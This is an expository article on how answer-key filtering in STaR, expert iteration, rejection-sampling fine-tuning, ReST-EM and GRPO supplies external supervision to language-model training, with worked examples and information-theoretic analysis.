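# Answer-Key Filtering in STaR and Expert Iteration as External Supervision

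## How answer-key filtering works

STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner) is a method for training a language model on its own written reasoning. The model works through a large set of questions, writing out its steps before each answer. A program then compares the model's answers with reference answers that existed before the training began. The program keeps the written steps as training data where the two answers match and discards the rest. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) wrote in *STaR* that the procedure "lets a model improve itself", and self-improvement remains a common label for methods of this kind. But the comparison requires reference answers from outside the model, so it is an open question for all these methods how much of the gain is due to the model's own reasoning and how much to those answers.

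A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), given the text so far. Sampling from the model means drawing one token according to those probabilities, appending it to the text, and repeating until the text ends. A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. At a high temperature, the same question can produce many different texts. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it produces only one text per question. A rationale is the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. Researchers can get a model to write rationales with a few-shot prompt, which puts a few worked examples before the question. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters to make a chosen set of example texts more probable.

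An answer key is a set of reference answers made outside the model. In answer-key filtering, a program compares the final answer of each sampled rationale with the key and keeps the rationale for training only if the two match. Keys come from different sources. In the STaR experiments, a script generated the addition problems, while crowdworkers had written the 12,247 multiple-choice questions of CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. Human-made keys have some odd entries. For example, one CommonsenseQA question asks where Billy might have been while he waited for his wife to arrive from France, and the key gives "train station" although "airport" is among the options. The final answers that pass the filter are therefore correct only where the key is right.

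### The STaR loop, line by line

The algorithm takes three inputs: a pretrained model $M$, a dataset of questions $x_i$ with reference answers $y_i$, and a few-shot prompt. For CommonsenseQA, the prompt contained ten questions with rationales, which Zelikman and colleagues adapted from earlier work and corrected in places. The model was GPT-J, which is openly available and has six billion parameters. The running example is a question from the dataset: how is a dog likely to communicate with another dog? The options are (a) reproduce, (b) bark, (c) do many things, (d) clone and (e) jump up, and the correct answer according to the key is (b).

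Line 1 of the algorithm copies the original model and names the copy $M_0$. Line 2 starts the outer loop over rounds $n = 1, 2, \dots, N$.

Line 3 runs the current model $M_{n-1}$ on every question to generate a rationale $\hat r_i$ and then an answer $\hat y_i$. STaR uses greedy decoding here, so each question gets one attempt per round. GPT-J got the dog question wrong at first. Suppose it wrote a sentence about how dogs behave when they meet, then answered "jump up".

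Line 4 runs the model on the questions again, this time with a hint in the prompt, where the word CORRECT appears beside option (b). Zelikman and colleagues call this step rationalization. With this hint, GPT-J wrote that the answer must be a way for a dog to communicate with another dog, that "dogs bark to communicate with each other", and that the answer is therefore bark. The pseudocode runs this step on all the questions, but the output matters only for those the model got wrong in line 3.

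Line 5 is the answer-key filter:

$$\mathcal D_n = \{(x_i, \hat r_i, y_i) : \hat y_i = y_i\}.$$

The filter discards the first attempt at the dog question because its answer, "jump up", does not match the answer key, "bark". The quality of its rationale makes no difference.

Line 6 applies a second filter, this time to the hinted attempts:

$$\mathcal D_n^{\text{rat}} = \{(x_i, \hat r_i^{\,\text{rat}}, y_i) : \hat y_i \neq y_i \ \text{and}\ \hat y_i^{\,\text{rat}} = y_i\}.$$

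The dog question meets both conditions, since the model failed it without the hint and reached the key's answer with it. The program stores the question, the rationale about barking and the answer (b), and deletes the hint. The training example looks as if the model had found the answer without help.

Line 7 fine-tunes on the two sets together. To limit overfitting, each round trains the original model $M$ rather than $M_{n-1}$. The resulting model, $M_n$, starts the next round. If $M_1$ now answers "bark" without a hint, its own rationale passes the filter in line 5 and the hinted one is no longer needed. If it fails again, line 4 produces a new hinted rationale. Zelikman and colleagues repeated the rounds until accuracy stopped rising.

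The algorithm uses the answer key in two ways. The filters in lines 5 and 6 use it to check whether each attempt matches, which provides one bit per attempt, while the hint in line 4 gives the model the answer itself. A filter can only select among texts that the model already produces. Zelikman and colleagues therefore added rationalization, because without it a question that the model keeps failing supplies no training signal, and improvement ends once the model stops solving new questions.

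### The filter as a policy gradient

The loop looks like ordinary fine-tuning on selected data, but it has a close relation to reinforcement learning, in which a system adjusts its behaviour to obtain a higher reward. In that vocabulary the model is a policy, a probability distribution over outputs. Let the reward be 1 if the answer matches the key and 0 otherwise (the gold reward). The total expected reward over the dataset is

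$$J = \sum_i \sum_{(r,\,y)} p_M(r, y \mid x_i)\,\mathbb 1(y = y_i),$$

where the inner sum runs over every rationale $r$ and answer $y$ that the model could write, $p_M(r, y \mid x_i)$ is the probability that it writes them, and the indicator $\mathbb 1(\cdot)$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 when it does not. For a single question the inner sum is just the probability that the model samples the right answer, so $J$ is the expected number of right answers.

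To raise $J$ one needs its gradient, the direction in parameter space along which it grows fastest. The parameters affect $J$ only through the sampling probabilities, and for any probability $p$ it holds that $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$. Substituting this into the derivative leaves each text weighted by its own probability, so the result is again an average over samples:

$$\nabla J = \sum_i \sum_{(r,\,y)} p_M(r, y \mid x_i)\,\mathbb 1(y = y_i)\,\nabla \log p_M(r, y \mid x_i).$$

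Fine-tuning on a sampled text follows the gradient $\nabla \log p_M(r, y \mid x_i)$, the direction that makes that text more probable. The indicator multiplies this gradient by 1 if the answer matches the key and by 0 otherwise. The attempt that ended in "jump up" therefore has no effect on the update, while an attempt that ends in "bark" contributes its full gradient. Deleting wrong samples from the fine-tuning set is the same operation as multiplying their gradients by zero. A wrong text still tends to lose probability, but only indirectly, because the probabilities of all texts sum to one.

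The formula also shows a weakness. Because the rationale $r$ appears inside the logarithm but not inside the indicator, a matching answer reinforces every token of the rationale before it, whether or not the steps are valid. Zelikman and colleagues explicitly assume that rationales leading to correct answers are better than those leading to incorrect ones. This assumption is somewhat doubtful on CommonsenseQA, where a random guess among five options matches the key about 20% of the time and simple heuristics such as semantic similarity reach about 30%. The kept rationales did include circular and irrelevant ones.

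STaR only approximates this gradient. It uses greedy decoding instead of random sampling, which reduces variance but can bias which rationales the model explores, and it takes many gradient steps on the same batch of samples. Rationalization departs further from the gradient because hinted rationales come from $p(r \mid x, y)$, which is conditional on the answer, instead of $p(r \mid x)$. From the second round on, the samples come from $M_{n-1}$ but line 7 restarts training from $M$, so the equation fits the first round best.

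### What STaR achieved in 2022

Zelikman and colleagues tested the method on CommonsenseQA, GSM8K (a set of grade-school word problems) and whole-number addition. GPT-J's results on the first two were as follows.

| GPT-J (6B) | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompt with rationales, no training | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuning on answers alone | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR, filter only | 68.8% | 10.1% |
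| STaR with rationalization | 72.5% | 10.7% |

On CommonsenseQA, the last figure nearly equals the 73.0% of a fine-tuned GPT-3, a model about thirty times larger. On addition, the model reached 89.5% overall after 16 iterations, compared with 76.3% for a baseline that learned from 10,000 examples without rationales. Accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32% after one round with rationalization, whereas without it the model made little progress on sums of a given length until it had mastered the next shorter length.

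These results are old, and the GSM8K scores in particular are very low by later standards. The table compares different ways of using an answer key, but it can't show what the key contributes because no row shows training without one. All three trained models had access to the same key. Fine-tuning on answers alone used every entry, while STaR with only the filter trained on 69.7% of the CommonsenseQA questions and 25.0% of the GSM8K questions.

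The gap between 60.0% and 68.8% appeared when the few-shot examples stayed in the prompt during fine-tuning. When Zelikman and colleagues left them out, the filter alone gave 60.9%, hardly better than training on the bare answers, and the version with rationalization gave 69.9%. So a good part of the benefit on CommonsenseQA depended on the hint or on the ten worked examples. The numbers may also be slightly high, because they ran the loop until accuracy levelled off and reported the best result on the development set, as the test answers were not public.

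The starting model also has to solve enough problems for the filter to have solutions to keep. GPT-2, an earlier and smaller model, solved too few to begin the loop, even on addition.

### Expert iteration

Zelikman and colleagues named expert iteration as an inspiration for their loop. In expert iteration, a procedure stronger than the model produces good solutions, the model learns to imitate them, and the improved model then makes the procedure stronger. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced the method for Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges with a chain of stones.

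Their system paired an apprentice, a neural network that proposed moves quickly, with an expert, a tree search that simulated thousands of continuations from a position and favoured the moves that tended to win. In each round, the apprentice played against itself to generate positions, and the search worked out a strong move for each. A new apprentice then learned to predict those moves and guided the next search towards promising lines. A search with a trained network won 97% of its games against the same search without one. The final program won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former Computer Olympiad champion, when both ran 10,000 search iterations per move. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) classes the method as a form of approximate policy iteration and gives AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess, Go and shogi, as another instance.

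In Expert Iteration, the outside check is the rules of Hex. Every finished game has exactly one winner, which a short program can determine, so nobody has to write down the right move for any position. The rules also cover every position that self-play can reach, so there is no limit to the number of games that can be scored. By contrast, an answer key covers only the questions in it, and somebody has to produce each entry.

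Like expert iteration, STaR alternates between finding solutions and imitating them, but it has no search. Its closest equivalent to an expert is the model's own output after it has been checked against the answer key. Zelikman and colleagues also compare STaR to expert iteration and remark that their "expert" is fixed. In Hex, the expert is better than the apprentice because it looks ahead, whereas STaR's filtered samples are better than the unfiltered ones because the key has been used to remove wrong answers. The hinted samples also depend on the key, since it supplies the right answer used as the hint.

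### Rejection-sampling fine-tuning

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning uses many samples per question instead of a hint. In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) first fine-tuned LLaMA models on the human-written solutions in GSM8K. Each model then wrote 100 attempts at every training question, at a temperature of 0.7. A program discarded attempts with a wrong final answer or a calculation that didn't match Python's result. From the rest, it kept one attempt for each distinct list of equations. Yuan and colleagues added these attempts to the human solutions and fine-tuned the pretrained model once on the combined set.

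The fine-tuned model itself serves as the expert, with 100 tries per question. Each try is checked against the answer key, and a Python interpreter checks the arithmetic in the rationale. The interpreter works without a reference answer and is a small first step towards checking the reasoning as well as the result.

The method raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy on GSM8K from 35.9% to 41.7%. It did not improve LLaMA-33B (54.6% before, 54.5% after), because the larger model's correct solutions were mostly repetitive. On average, 88.7% of its attempts at the training questions were correct, so almost all passed the filter, but they contained only 2.78 distinct solutions per question, compared with 5.25 for the 7B model. Pooling the filtered samples of several models raised LLaMA-7B to 49.3%, though this is less clearly self-improvement, since the other models in the pool were newer or larger.

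More recent work often hands the sampling to a separate teacher model altogether. Deng, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rejection Sampling*, define the method in this way: a teacher generates $K$ attempts $\mathcal Y(x)$ at a problem $x$, and the training set keeps

$$\mathcal Y^+(x) = \{y \in \mathcal Y(x) : \operatorname{corr}(y) = 1\},$$

where $y$ now stands for a whole attempt and $\operatorname{corr}$ records whether its final answer is correct. *Teaching LLMs According to Their Aptitude* (2025) describes the same scheme with GPT-4 as an example of a teacher, and notes that the filtering stage depends on having ground-truth outputs. With a teacher, the student receives reasoning from outside in addition to the key's verdicts, so gains from this version say little about what a model can learn from its own samples.

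### ReST-EM

Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, returned to a loop of several rounds, with much larger models. In their method, ReST-EM, the model generates many outputs per problem, each output receives a reward of 0 or 1, and the original base model is trained on the outputs with reward 1. These steps then repeat. The experiments used Google's PaLM 2 models, with 32 samples per problem on MATH (competition mathematics) and 64 on APPS (programming tasks). The training set included at most ten solutions per problem so that easy problems would not dominate it.

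The expert is the previous round's model, sampled many times, with its outputs filtered by a program. On MATH, the program compares each final answer with the reference answer. On APPS, it runs the generated code against test cases, which test the code's behavior rather than its text.

The letters EM stand for expectation-maximization, a statistical technique for models with unobserved parts. Write $o$ for a complete output, rationale and answer together, and $R(x, o)$ for its reward. The first step forms the distribution

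$$q(o \mid x) \propto R(x, o)\, p_{\theta}(o \mid x),$$

and the second step fits the model to $q$. With a 0/1 reward, $q$ is simply the model's own distribution restricted to outputs that pass the check, with the surviving probabilities scaled up to sum to one. This account suits STaR's loop better than the policy gradient does, because it treats sampling from the old model and training the new one as separate steps. It also allows the training to start from the base model every time.

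Singh and colleagues dropped rationalization after it produced many more right answers with wrong reasoning in preliminary trials. On MATH, the method improved test accuracy by 5.94 percentage points for the smaller PaLM 2-S and by 6.34 for PaLM 2-L. Repeating the rounds helped on MATH, where PaLM 2-L reached 41.9% after three rounds, compared with 40.3% after a single round with three times as many samples. On APPS, most of the gain came in the first round and further rounds made the results worse, which Singh and colleagues attribute to overfitting on a small set of problems.

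One comparison by Singh and colleagues bears on what the model itself contributes. They took about 5,000 MATH questions for which the model had found a correct solution, and fine-tuned once on one human-written solution per question and once on one model-written solution per question. The model-written set gave the better result. Since the questions were the same and both sets ended in correct answers, the difference must lie in the text of the solutions. Singh and colleagues suggest that a model learns more easily from text close to what it would write anyway. The method still depends on outside input, though. They list the need for a set of training problems and a reward function among its limitations, and the paper's keywords include both "RL from external feedback" and "Self-Improvement".

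### RLVR and GRPO

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is the current form of the idea. The reward comes from a program, a proof checker or a reference answer, and training updates the model's parameters continually as new samples arrive, without separate rounds of data collection and fine-tuning. In mathematics the check is usually still an answer key. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) defines the reward as 1 if the model's response is equivalent to the reference answer $a$ and 0 otherwise. "Verifiable" here means that somebody has already supplied the answer, not that a program could work it out from the question alone.

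The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) calls the "workhorse" of the field. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as a cheaper variant of an older algorithm, PPO. In reinforcement learning it helps to compare each reward with a baseline, the reward one would have expected on that question. PPO estimates the baseline with a second neural network, typically about as large as the model under training. GRPO takes it from the samples themselves. For each question the model generates a group of $G$ outputs $o_1, \dots, o_G$ with rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$, and the group-relative advantage of output $i$ is

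$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $\sigma$ their standard deviation. Every token of output $i$ receives this same number. A positive advantage makes the tokens more probable, and a negative one makes them less probable.

With the gold reward, if a share $p$ of the group is correct, the mean reward is $p$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Each correct output then has the advantage $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each wrong one $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. If a model answers the dog question eight times and says "bark" twice, the two correct outputs get about $+1.73$ each and the six wrong ones about $-0.58$ each. If only one of the eight is correct, it gets about $+2.65$ and the others about $-0.38$ each. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from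 the question in that step.

This last case is fairly common. When Deng and colleagues sampled Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on a large set of mathematics problems, the model solved about 40% of them almost every time and failed about 18% almost every time. The formula has a different effect on questions where nearly all or nearly none of the outputs are correct. Dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the advantages on these questions, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out.

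The full objective wraps the advantage in two safeguards:

$$\mathcal J = \mathbb E\left[\frac1G \sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{1}{|o_i|} \sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|} \min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_i\big)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}.$$

Here $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of token $t$ under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. The clipping removes the incentive to move this ratio far from 1 in a single update. The last term penalizes distance from a fixed reference model. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* notes that many implementations drop this term. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which scores outputs with a rule-based verifier, also drops it.

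GRPO uses the better-than-average outputs in each group as the examples to follow, with no separate expert, and the check determines which outputs those are. The original version used the answer key only indirectly. *DeepSeekMath* scored outputs with a learned reward model, whose training data came from judgments of whether final answers were correct. Later work mostly dropped the reward model and set the reward by comparing answers directly with the key.

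The main change from STaR is in how wrong answers are treated. *DeepSeekMath* writes the gradients of all these methods in one form, as $\nabla \log$ of the model's token probabilities multiplied by a coefficient. For rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the coefficient is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one, the same as STaR's indicator. For GRPO, it can be negative. Some evidence suggests that wrong attempts are worth using. Deng and colleagues trained a model on sequences in which selected wrong attempts precede a correct one. With 15,000 problems, LLaMA3-8B's average over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 27.9% under plain rejection sampling to 34.0%, though the gain shrank to about 3 points with 100,000 problems. In *DeepSeekMath*'s own experiments with a 1.3B model, GRPO also outperformed an online version of rejection-sampling fine-tuning. However, the GRPO runs used the learned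 reward model and the other runs used the rule, so the difference in results may not be due to the training method alone.

Negative coefficients also make an error in the key more harmful. *DeepSeekMath* observes that all these methods rely fully on the reward signal, and that even PRM800K, a carefully annotated dataset of reasoning steps, contains about 20% incorrect annotations. Suppose that the key lists "jump up" for the dog question. STaR's filter would discard the rationales about barking and keep any that ended in "jump up", and its hint would prompt the model to write more rationales for "jump up". GRPO would also lower the probability of "bark" if at least one output in the group had answered "jump up". If none had, all the rewards would be zero and the error would do no harm.

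## Theory: what the answer key adds to the model's own samples

Zelikman and colleagues claim that STaR lets a model "improve itself", and also write that filtering by the final answer "can be seen as expert feedback" from a fixed "expert". The two descriptions are compatible, since the model writes the training text and the answer key determines which text to keep. But they suggest different explanations of the gains, and later work has developed three such explanations.

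### Supervision, elicitation, or supervision of answers only

On the supervision reading, the answer key provides a training signal, as any set of labels does, and the loop trains that signal into the model's parameters. In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues start from generate-and-test, an old scheme in which one procedure proposes candidate solutions and another checks them. A language model paired with a checker works this way, and can return correct answers even if most of its candidates are wrong, because the checker rejects the wrong ones. Training on the accepted candidates makes the model propose good ones more often, so it depends less on the checker. They call this "compiling the signal from the verifier into the model parameters". In a related article, *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?*, they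 similarly describe claimed cases of self-improvement as more a matter of "incrementally compiling the verifier signal into the base LLM".

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) write in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that a reward based on comparison with a given answer "retains human influence in the target attached to each task". They also separate the source of a reward from the algorithm that uses it. Switching from fine-tuning to GRPO therefore changes how the model learns from the verdicts, which still come from outside the model.

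The elicitation reading attributes most of the gain to pretraining, on the view that the model can already solve the problems, though not reliably, and the key makes it succeed more often. Zelikman and colleagues themselves wrote that STaR uses the model's "pre-existing reasoning ability", and GPT-J's scores before training partly support this. It scored 20.9% on CommonsenseQA, about what random guessing would give, when its few-shot prompt contained only answers, and 36.6% when the prompt also included rationales.

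Later evidence for elicitation comes mainly from comparing pass@1 with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ samples is correct. pass@1 measures how reliable a model is, while pass@k for a large $k$ measures how many problems it can solve at all. Wen, Liu and Zheng (2026) describe how some models improve on pass@1 after RLVR but not on pass@k. DeepSeekMath first reported this pattern in 2024, and Yue and colleagues studied it systematically in 2025. The pattern suggests that training made known solutions more frequent without adding new ones. However, pass@k counts every correct final answer, including lucky guesses, so it can overstate what the base model could solve.

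The third reading is that the key supervises only the answers. Kambhampati and colleagues hold this view as well, noting that the training makes correct answers more likely "with no guarantees of trace correctness", where the trace is the text before the answer. Zelikman and colleagues presented the same feature as an advantage, since STaR builds a large set of rationales "without needing to check new rationales' correctness". But they also found that when they sampled at temperatures of 0.5 or 0.7 instead of using rationalization, more correct answers came with incorrect reasoning, and the resulting models were consistently worse than those trained without rationalization. On addition, the written working became meaningless.

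The three readings are compatible because one concerns where the information comes from, another where the ability comes from, and the third what the check covers. But they lead to different predictions. If the key supplies most of the useful signal, removing or corrupting it should stop the gains. If the key mostly elicits ability the model already has, an easier-to-obtain signal that selects roughly the same samples should work almost as well. If the key supervises only answers, accuracy could rise without an increase in the share of correct answers that come with sound rationales (valid steps that support the answer).

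### How many labels STaR uses

For STaR with rationalization on CommonsenseQA, Zelikman and colleagues list 86.7% of the training data as used, with 78.2% from ordinary attempts and 8.5% from hinted ones. These figures count only the examples the program kept, but it had to consult the key on all 9,741 training questions to decide which to keep. The percentages imply that about 7,600 questions passed without a hint and about 2,100 went on to a hinted attempt, of which some 830 passed. The remaining 1,300 or so contributed no training text, although the program had compared the model's answers with the key and put the correct option in the prompt.

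STaR used as many labels as the baseline trained on answers alone. The difference between the number of examples kept and the number of labels consulted is larger on GSM8K, where the final model trained on 28.7% of the data but all 7,473 training questions have a reference answer.

### How much information the verdicts carry

A label can be consulted without revealing its full content. If an attempt is correct with probability $p$, a verdict of right or wrong carries on average

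$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits, where one bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both are equally likely. At GPT-J's initial pass rate of 36.6%, this is about 0.95 bit. The full answer to a five-way question carries up to $\log_2 5 \approx 2.32$ bits. For the whole training set, one round of verdicts comes to at most about 9,200 bits, slightly more than a kilobyte, compared with at most 22,600 bits for the complete key.

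The calculation assumes one attempt per question and that the pass rate on the development set also holds for the training questions. It also assumes that nobody can predict which questions the model will get right. If some are obviously easy, their verdicts are less surprising and the average falls below 0.95 bit. The 2.32-bit figure assumes that all five options are equally likely beforehand.

The hint supplies the rest of the information. After a wrong attempt, four options remain, and if they are equally likely, identifying the correct one adds another 2 bits. STaR with rationalization therefore gives the model access to the complete key, while the filter alone reveals less than half of it in the first round. Later rounds reveal more only where the model changes a wrong answer. On GSM8K, where GPT-J initially solved 3.1% of the problems, a verdict provides only about 0.2 bit because it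 is nearly always "wrong".

A kilobyte is very little for a model with six billion parameters and could hardly contain instructions for commonsense reasoning, which favours the elicitation reading. But the number of bits does not measure their usefulness. If a model has two ways of answering and only one works, a single bit is enough to identify which one, and accuracy may depend almost entirely on that bit.

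Another objection to the supervision reading is that fine-tuning on answers alone used the same 9,741 labels, each in full, and reached 60.0%, while STaR with only the filter received less information from the key and reached 68.8%. The labels can't explain this difference, so the rationales must add something, though it is harder to determine what. The model that wrote rationales could work through intermediate steps at test time, while the model trained on answers alone had to answer immediately. Some of the benefit probably also came from the ten worked examples, since the gap nearly vanished without them.

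### One update with the key and one with a vote

To isolate the answer key's contribution, one can replace the key with something the model produces itself. Zelikman and colleagues suggested sampling many rationales for a question and treating the most frequent answer as the reference answer. This answer, called a pseudo-label, would let STaR run on questions without reference answers.

Both versions can use the same training objective. Let $\pi_0$ be the current model, $o$ a complete output and $R(x,o)$ its reward. The aim is a new model $\pi$ with a high expected reward that stays close to $\pi_0$:

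$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb E_{o\sim\pi}[R(x,o)]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

The second term is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. To solve this, define

$$q(o\mid x)=\frac{\pi_0(o\mid x)\,e^{R(x,o)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting $q$ into the objective turns it into $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,q)$. The first part doesn't depend on $\pi$. The divergence in the second part is never negative and equals zero only when $\pi=q$, so $q$ is the optimum.

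With a reward of 0 or 1, the update multiplies the probability of every accepted output by $w=e^{1/\beta}$, leaves the others alone, and rescales everything. If the accepted outputs had total probability $p$, they now have

$$p'=\frac{wp}{wp+1-p}.$$

Each step multiplies the odds $p/(1-p)$ by $w$. As $\beta$ approaches zero, $w$ grows without limit and only accepted outputs remain, which gives the hard filter of ReST-EM.

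Suppose $w=2$ and the model answers the dog question with "jump up" 40% of the time, the correct "bark" 30% of the time, and one of the other three options the remaining 30%. The key accepts "bark", whereas the vote, with enough samples, accepts "jump up".

| Full updates | "bark", with key | "jump up", with key | "bark", with vote | "jump up", with vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
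| 1 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.96 |

The two runs start from the same model and use the same formula, so the answer key alone accounts for the difference. The vote is also noisy with few samples. Out of eight, "bark" would outnumber "jump up" about 29% of the time.

If "bark" had been the majority answer, both rewards would have accepted the same outputs and the updates would have been identical. The key's effect therefore depends on the question. Let maj@k be the share of questions for which the most frequent of $k$ answers is correct. On those questions the key adds nothing to the vote. On a further share, equal to pass@k minus maj@k, the most frequent answer is wrong but at least one sample is correct, so the key rewards correct samples where the vote would reward wrong ones. On the remaining questions no sample is correct,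 so the key gives every output a reward of 0 and the model doesn't change, whereas the vote still reinforces a wrong answer. The key's only contribution on these questions is to prevent this reinforcement, unless the method also uses it for hints.

The formula also supports part of the elicitation reading. It only rescales probabilities the model already assigns, so an output with probability zero stays at zero. Language models rarely assign exactly zero, but a correct solution with a probability of one in a billion will almost certainly not be sampled.

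It also supports the view that the key supervises only answers. Suppose the 0.30 for "bark" consists of 0.20 with sound rationales and 0.10 with unsound ones. After two updates with the key, these become 0.42 and 0.21. Sound rationales are more common overall because wrong answers have lost probability, but the unsound rationales for "bark" have grown at the same rate, so two thirds of the "bark" outputs still have sound rationales.

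### The limit of repeated voting

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026), He, Zuo and colleagues study what happens when such updates continue. In each round $k$, their procedure draws $N$ outputs for a prompt, finds the majority answer, rewards the outputs that contain it, and makes one update. Write $p^{(k)}$ for the model's total probability of giving the majority answer in round $k$. Their Theorem 1 has two assumptions:

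- Majority stability: the majority answer in every round is the same as in the first. He and colleagues state that this holds when $N$ is large enough.
- Effective learning: the probability of that answer rises in every round, so $p^{(k+1)}>p^{(k)}$.

Under these assumptions, according to the theorem, $p^{(k)}$ converges geometrically to 1 with rate $e^{-1/\beta}$. The model's limit is its initial distribution restricted to the first majority answer:

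$$\pi_\infty(o\mid x)=\frac{\pi_0(o\mid x)}{\sum_{o':\,\operatorname{ans}(o')=a_0}\pi_0(o'\mid x)}\quad\text{if }\operatorname{ans}(o)=a_0,$$

and 0 otherwise. Here $\operatorname{ans}(o)$ is the final answer in $o$ and $a_0$ is the first majority answer. The result is the same whether $a_0$ is right or wrong.

The rate matches the full update derived above. Once $p$ is close to 1, each full update divides the remaining probability $1-p$ by about $e^{1/\beta}$, so in the dog example $1-p$ roughly halves each time. Actual training makes a single gradient update per round, and He and colleagues place its result between no change and the full update. Their statement of effective learning allows the probability to rise forever and still level off below 1. So the stated rate is better understood as the fastest possible one, and convergence to 1 also requires that the steps don't shrink too quickly.

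The same reasoning applies with a key. The correct answer replaces the majority answer, and stability holds automatically because the key does not change between rounds. In the limit of repeated updates, the model reaches its initial distribution restricted to correct answers. In both cases, training on a single prompt concentrates probability on outputs the model could already produce. He and colleagues describe training with a model's own signals as amplifying existing preferences rather than discovering new knowledge. For a single prompt, that description also fits training with a key, although the key can amplify a weak preference.

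The theorem treats each prompt as if it had its own model, but in practice all prompts share the same parameters. A test question has no entry in the training key, so any improvement on it must come from training on other questions. In STaR this is true of the training questions as well. Greedy decoding gives one attempt per question in each round, so the filter determines which questions the model learns from, rather than which of several answers to a question it learns. Training GPT-J on its own greedy answer to the dog question only makes that answer more likely. A new greedy answer has to come from training on other questions or from the hint.

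Because questions share parameters, training on some can improve or worsen the model's answers to others. Suppose the majority vote is right on most questions, and rationales of a certain form, such as stating what the answer must be like and then checking each option, lead to right answers more often than others. Training could make this form more common everywhere, including on questions where the majority is wrong. If a bad habit produces the majority answers, training can spread that habit instead. He et al. observed the favourable case in small runs, where training on problems with mostly wrong pseudo-labels corrected the model's answers to two other problems. The single-prompt theorem does not determine which effect will be stronger.

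### Sharpening

Voting is just one way for a model to score its own outputs. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, analyse the general case. They start from an apparent contradiction with the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which implies that processing a model's outputs can't create information that the model lacks. For a fixed set of questions, let $A$ be the correct answers, $M$ the original model and $M'$ the model after training on its own samples. Without a key,

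$$I(A;M')\le I(A;M),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity provides about another. If training also uses the key's verdicts $V$, the bound becomes

$$I(A;M')\le I(A;M)+H(V\mid M).$$

The extra term is the uncertainty about the verdicts that remains for someone who already knows the model. For the first round of STaR's filter on CommonsenseQA, it is at most the 9,200 bits estimated above.

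The inequality limits information, but accuracy can rise without new information. Huang and colleagues describe the hypothesis that models contain "hidden knowledge" that ordinary sampling often fails to extract. One possible reason is that a model can easily calculate the probability of a given response, but finding its most probable response can require an infeasible search. Self-improvement would then reduce the computation needed, because the model would learn to directly produce answers that previously required generating and comparing many samples.

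Huang and colleagues define a self-reward $r_{\text{self}}(o\mid x)$ that depends only on the original model $\pi_0$. Sharpening is any process that shifts the model towards outputs with a high self-reward. Their theorems mostly concern the simplest choice, $r_{\text{self}}=\log\pi_0(o\mid x)$, which favours the outputs that the model finds most probable. Let $o^*(x)$ be the most probable output for prompt $x$, assuming for simplicity that there is only one. A model $\hat\pi$ is $(\epsilon,\delta)$-sharpened if

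$$\Pr_x\big[\hat\pi(o^*(x)\mid x)\ge 1-\delta\big]\ge 1-\epsilon.$$

For example, with $\epsilon=0.05$ and $\delta=0.1$, the model must give its original most probable output at least 90% of the time on at least 95% of prompts.

One algorithm for this closely resembles rejection sampling. It draws $N$ outputs per prompt, keeps the one with the highest probability under the original model, and fine-tunes on the results. Its cost depends on how often the target output appears in the samples, which the coverage coefficient measures:

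$$C_{\text{cov}}=\mathbb E_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_0(o^*(x)\mid x)}\right].$$

If the most probable output has probability 0.5 on half of the prompts and 0.001 on the other half, the coefficient is 501, nearly all of it due to the second half. Huang and colleagues prove that the algorithm succeeds with probability at least $1-\rho$ after

$$m=O\left(\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\,\log(|\Pi|/\rho)\,\log(1/\delta)}{\delta\,\epsilon^2}\right)$$

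samples in total, where $\Pi$ is the set of models that training can choose from. This assumes that $\Pi$ includes a model that reproduces the selected outputs' distribution. They also prove a worst-case lower bound with nearly the same dependence on coverage and $\epsilon$, for methods that draw the same number of outputs for every prompt and evaluate their probabilities. A variant that adapts the number of outputs to each prompt can get below this bound, and its cost grows with $1/\epsilon$ instead of $1/\epsilon^2$.

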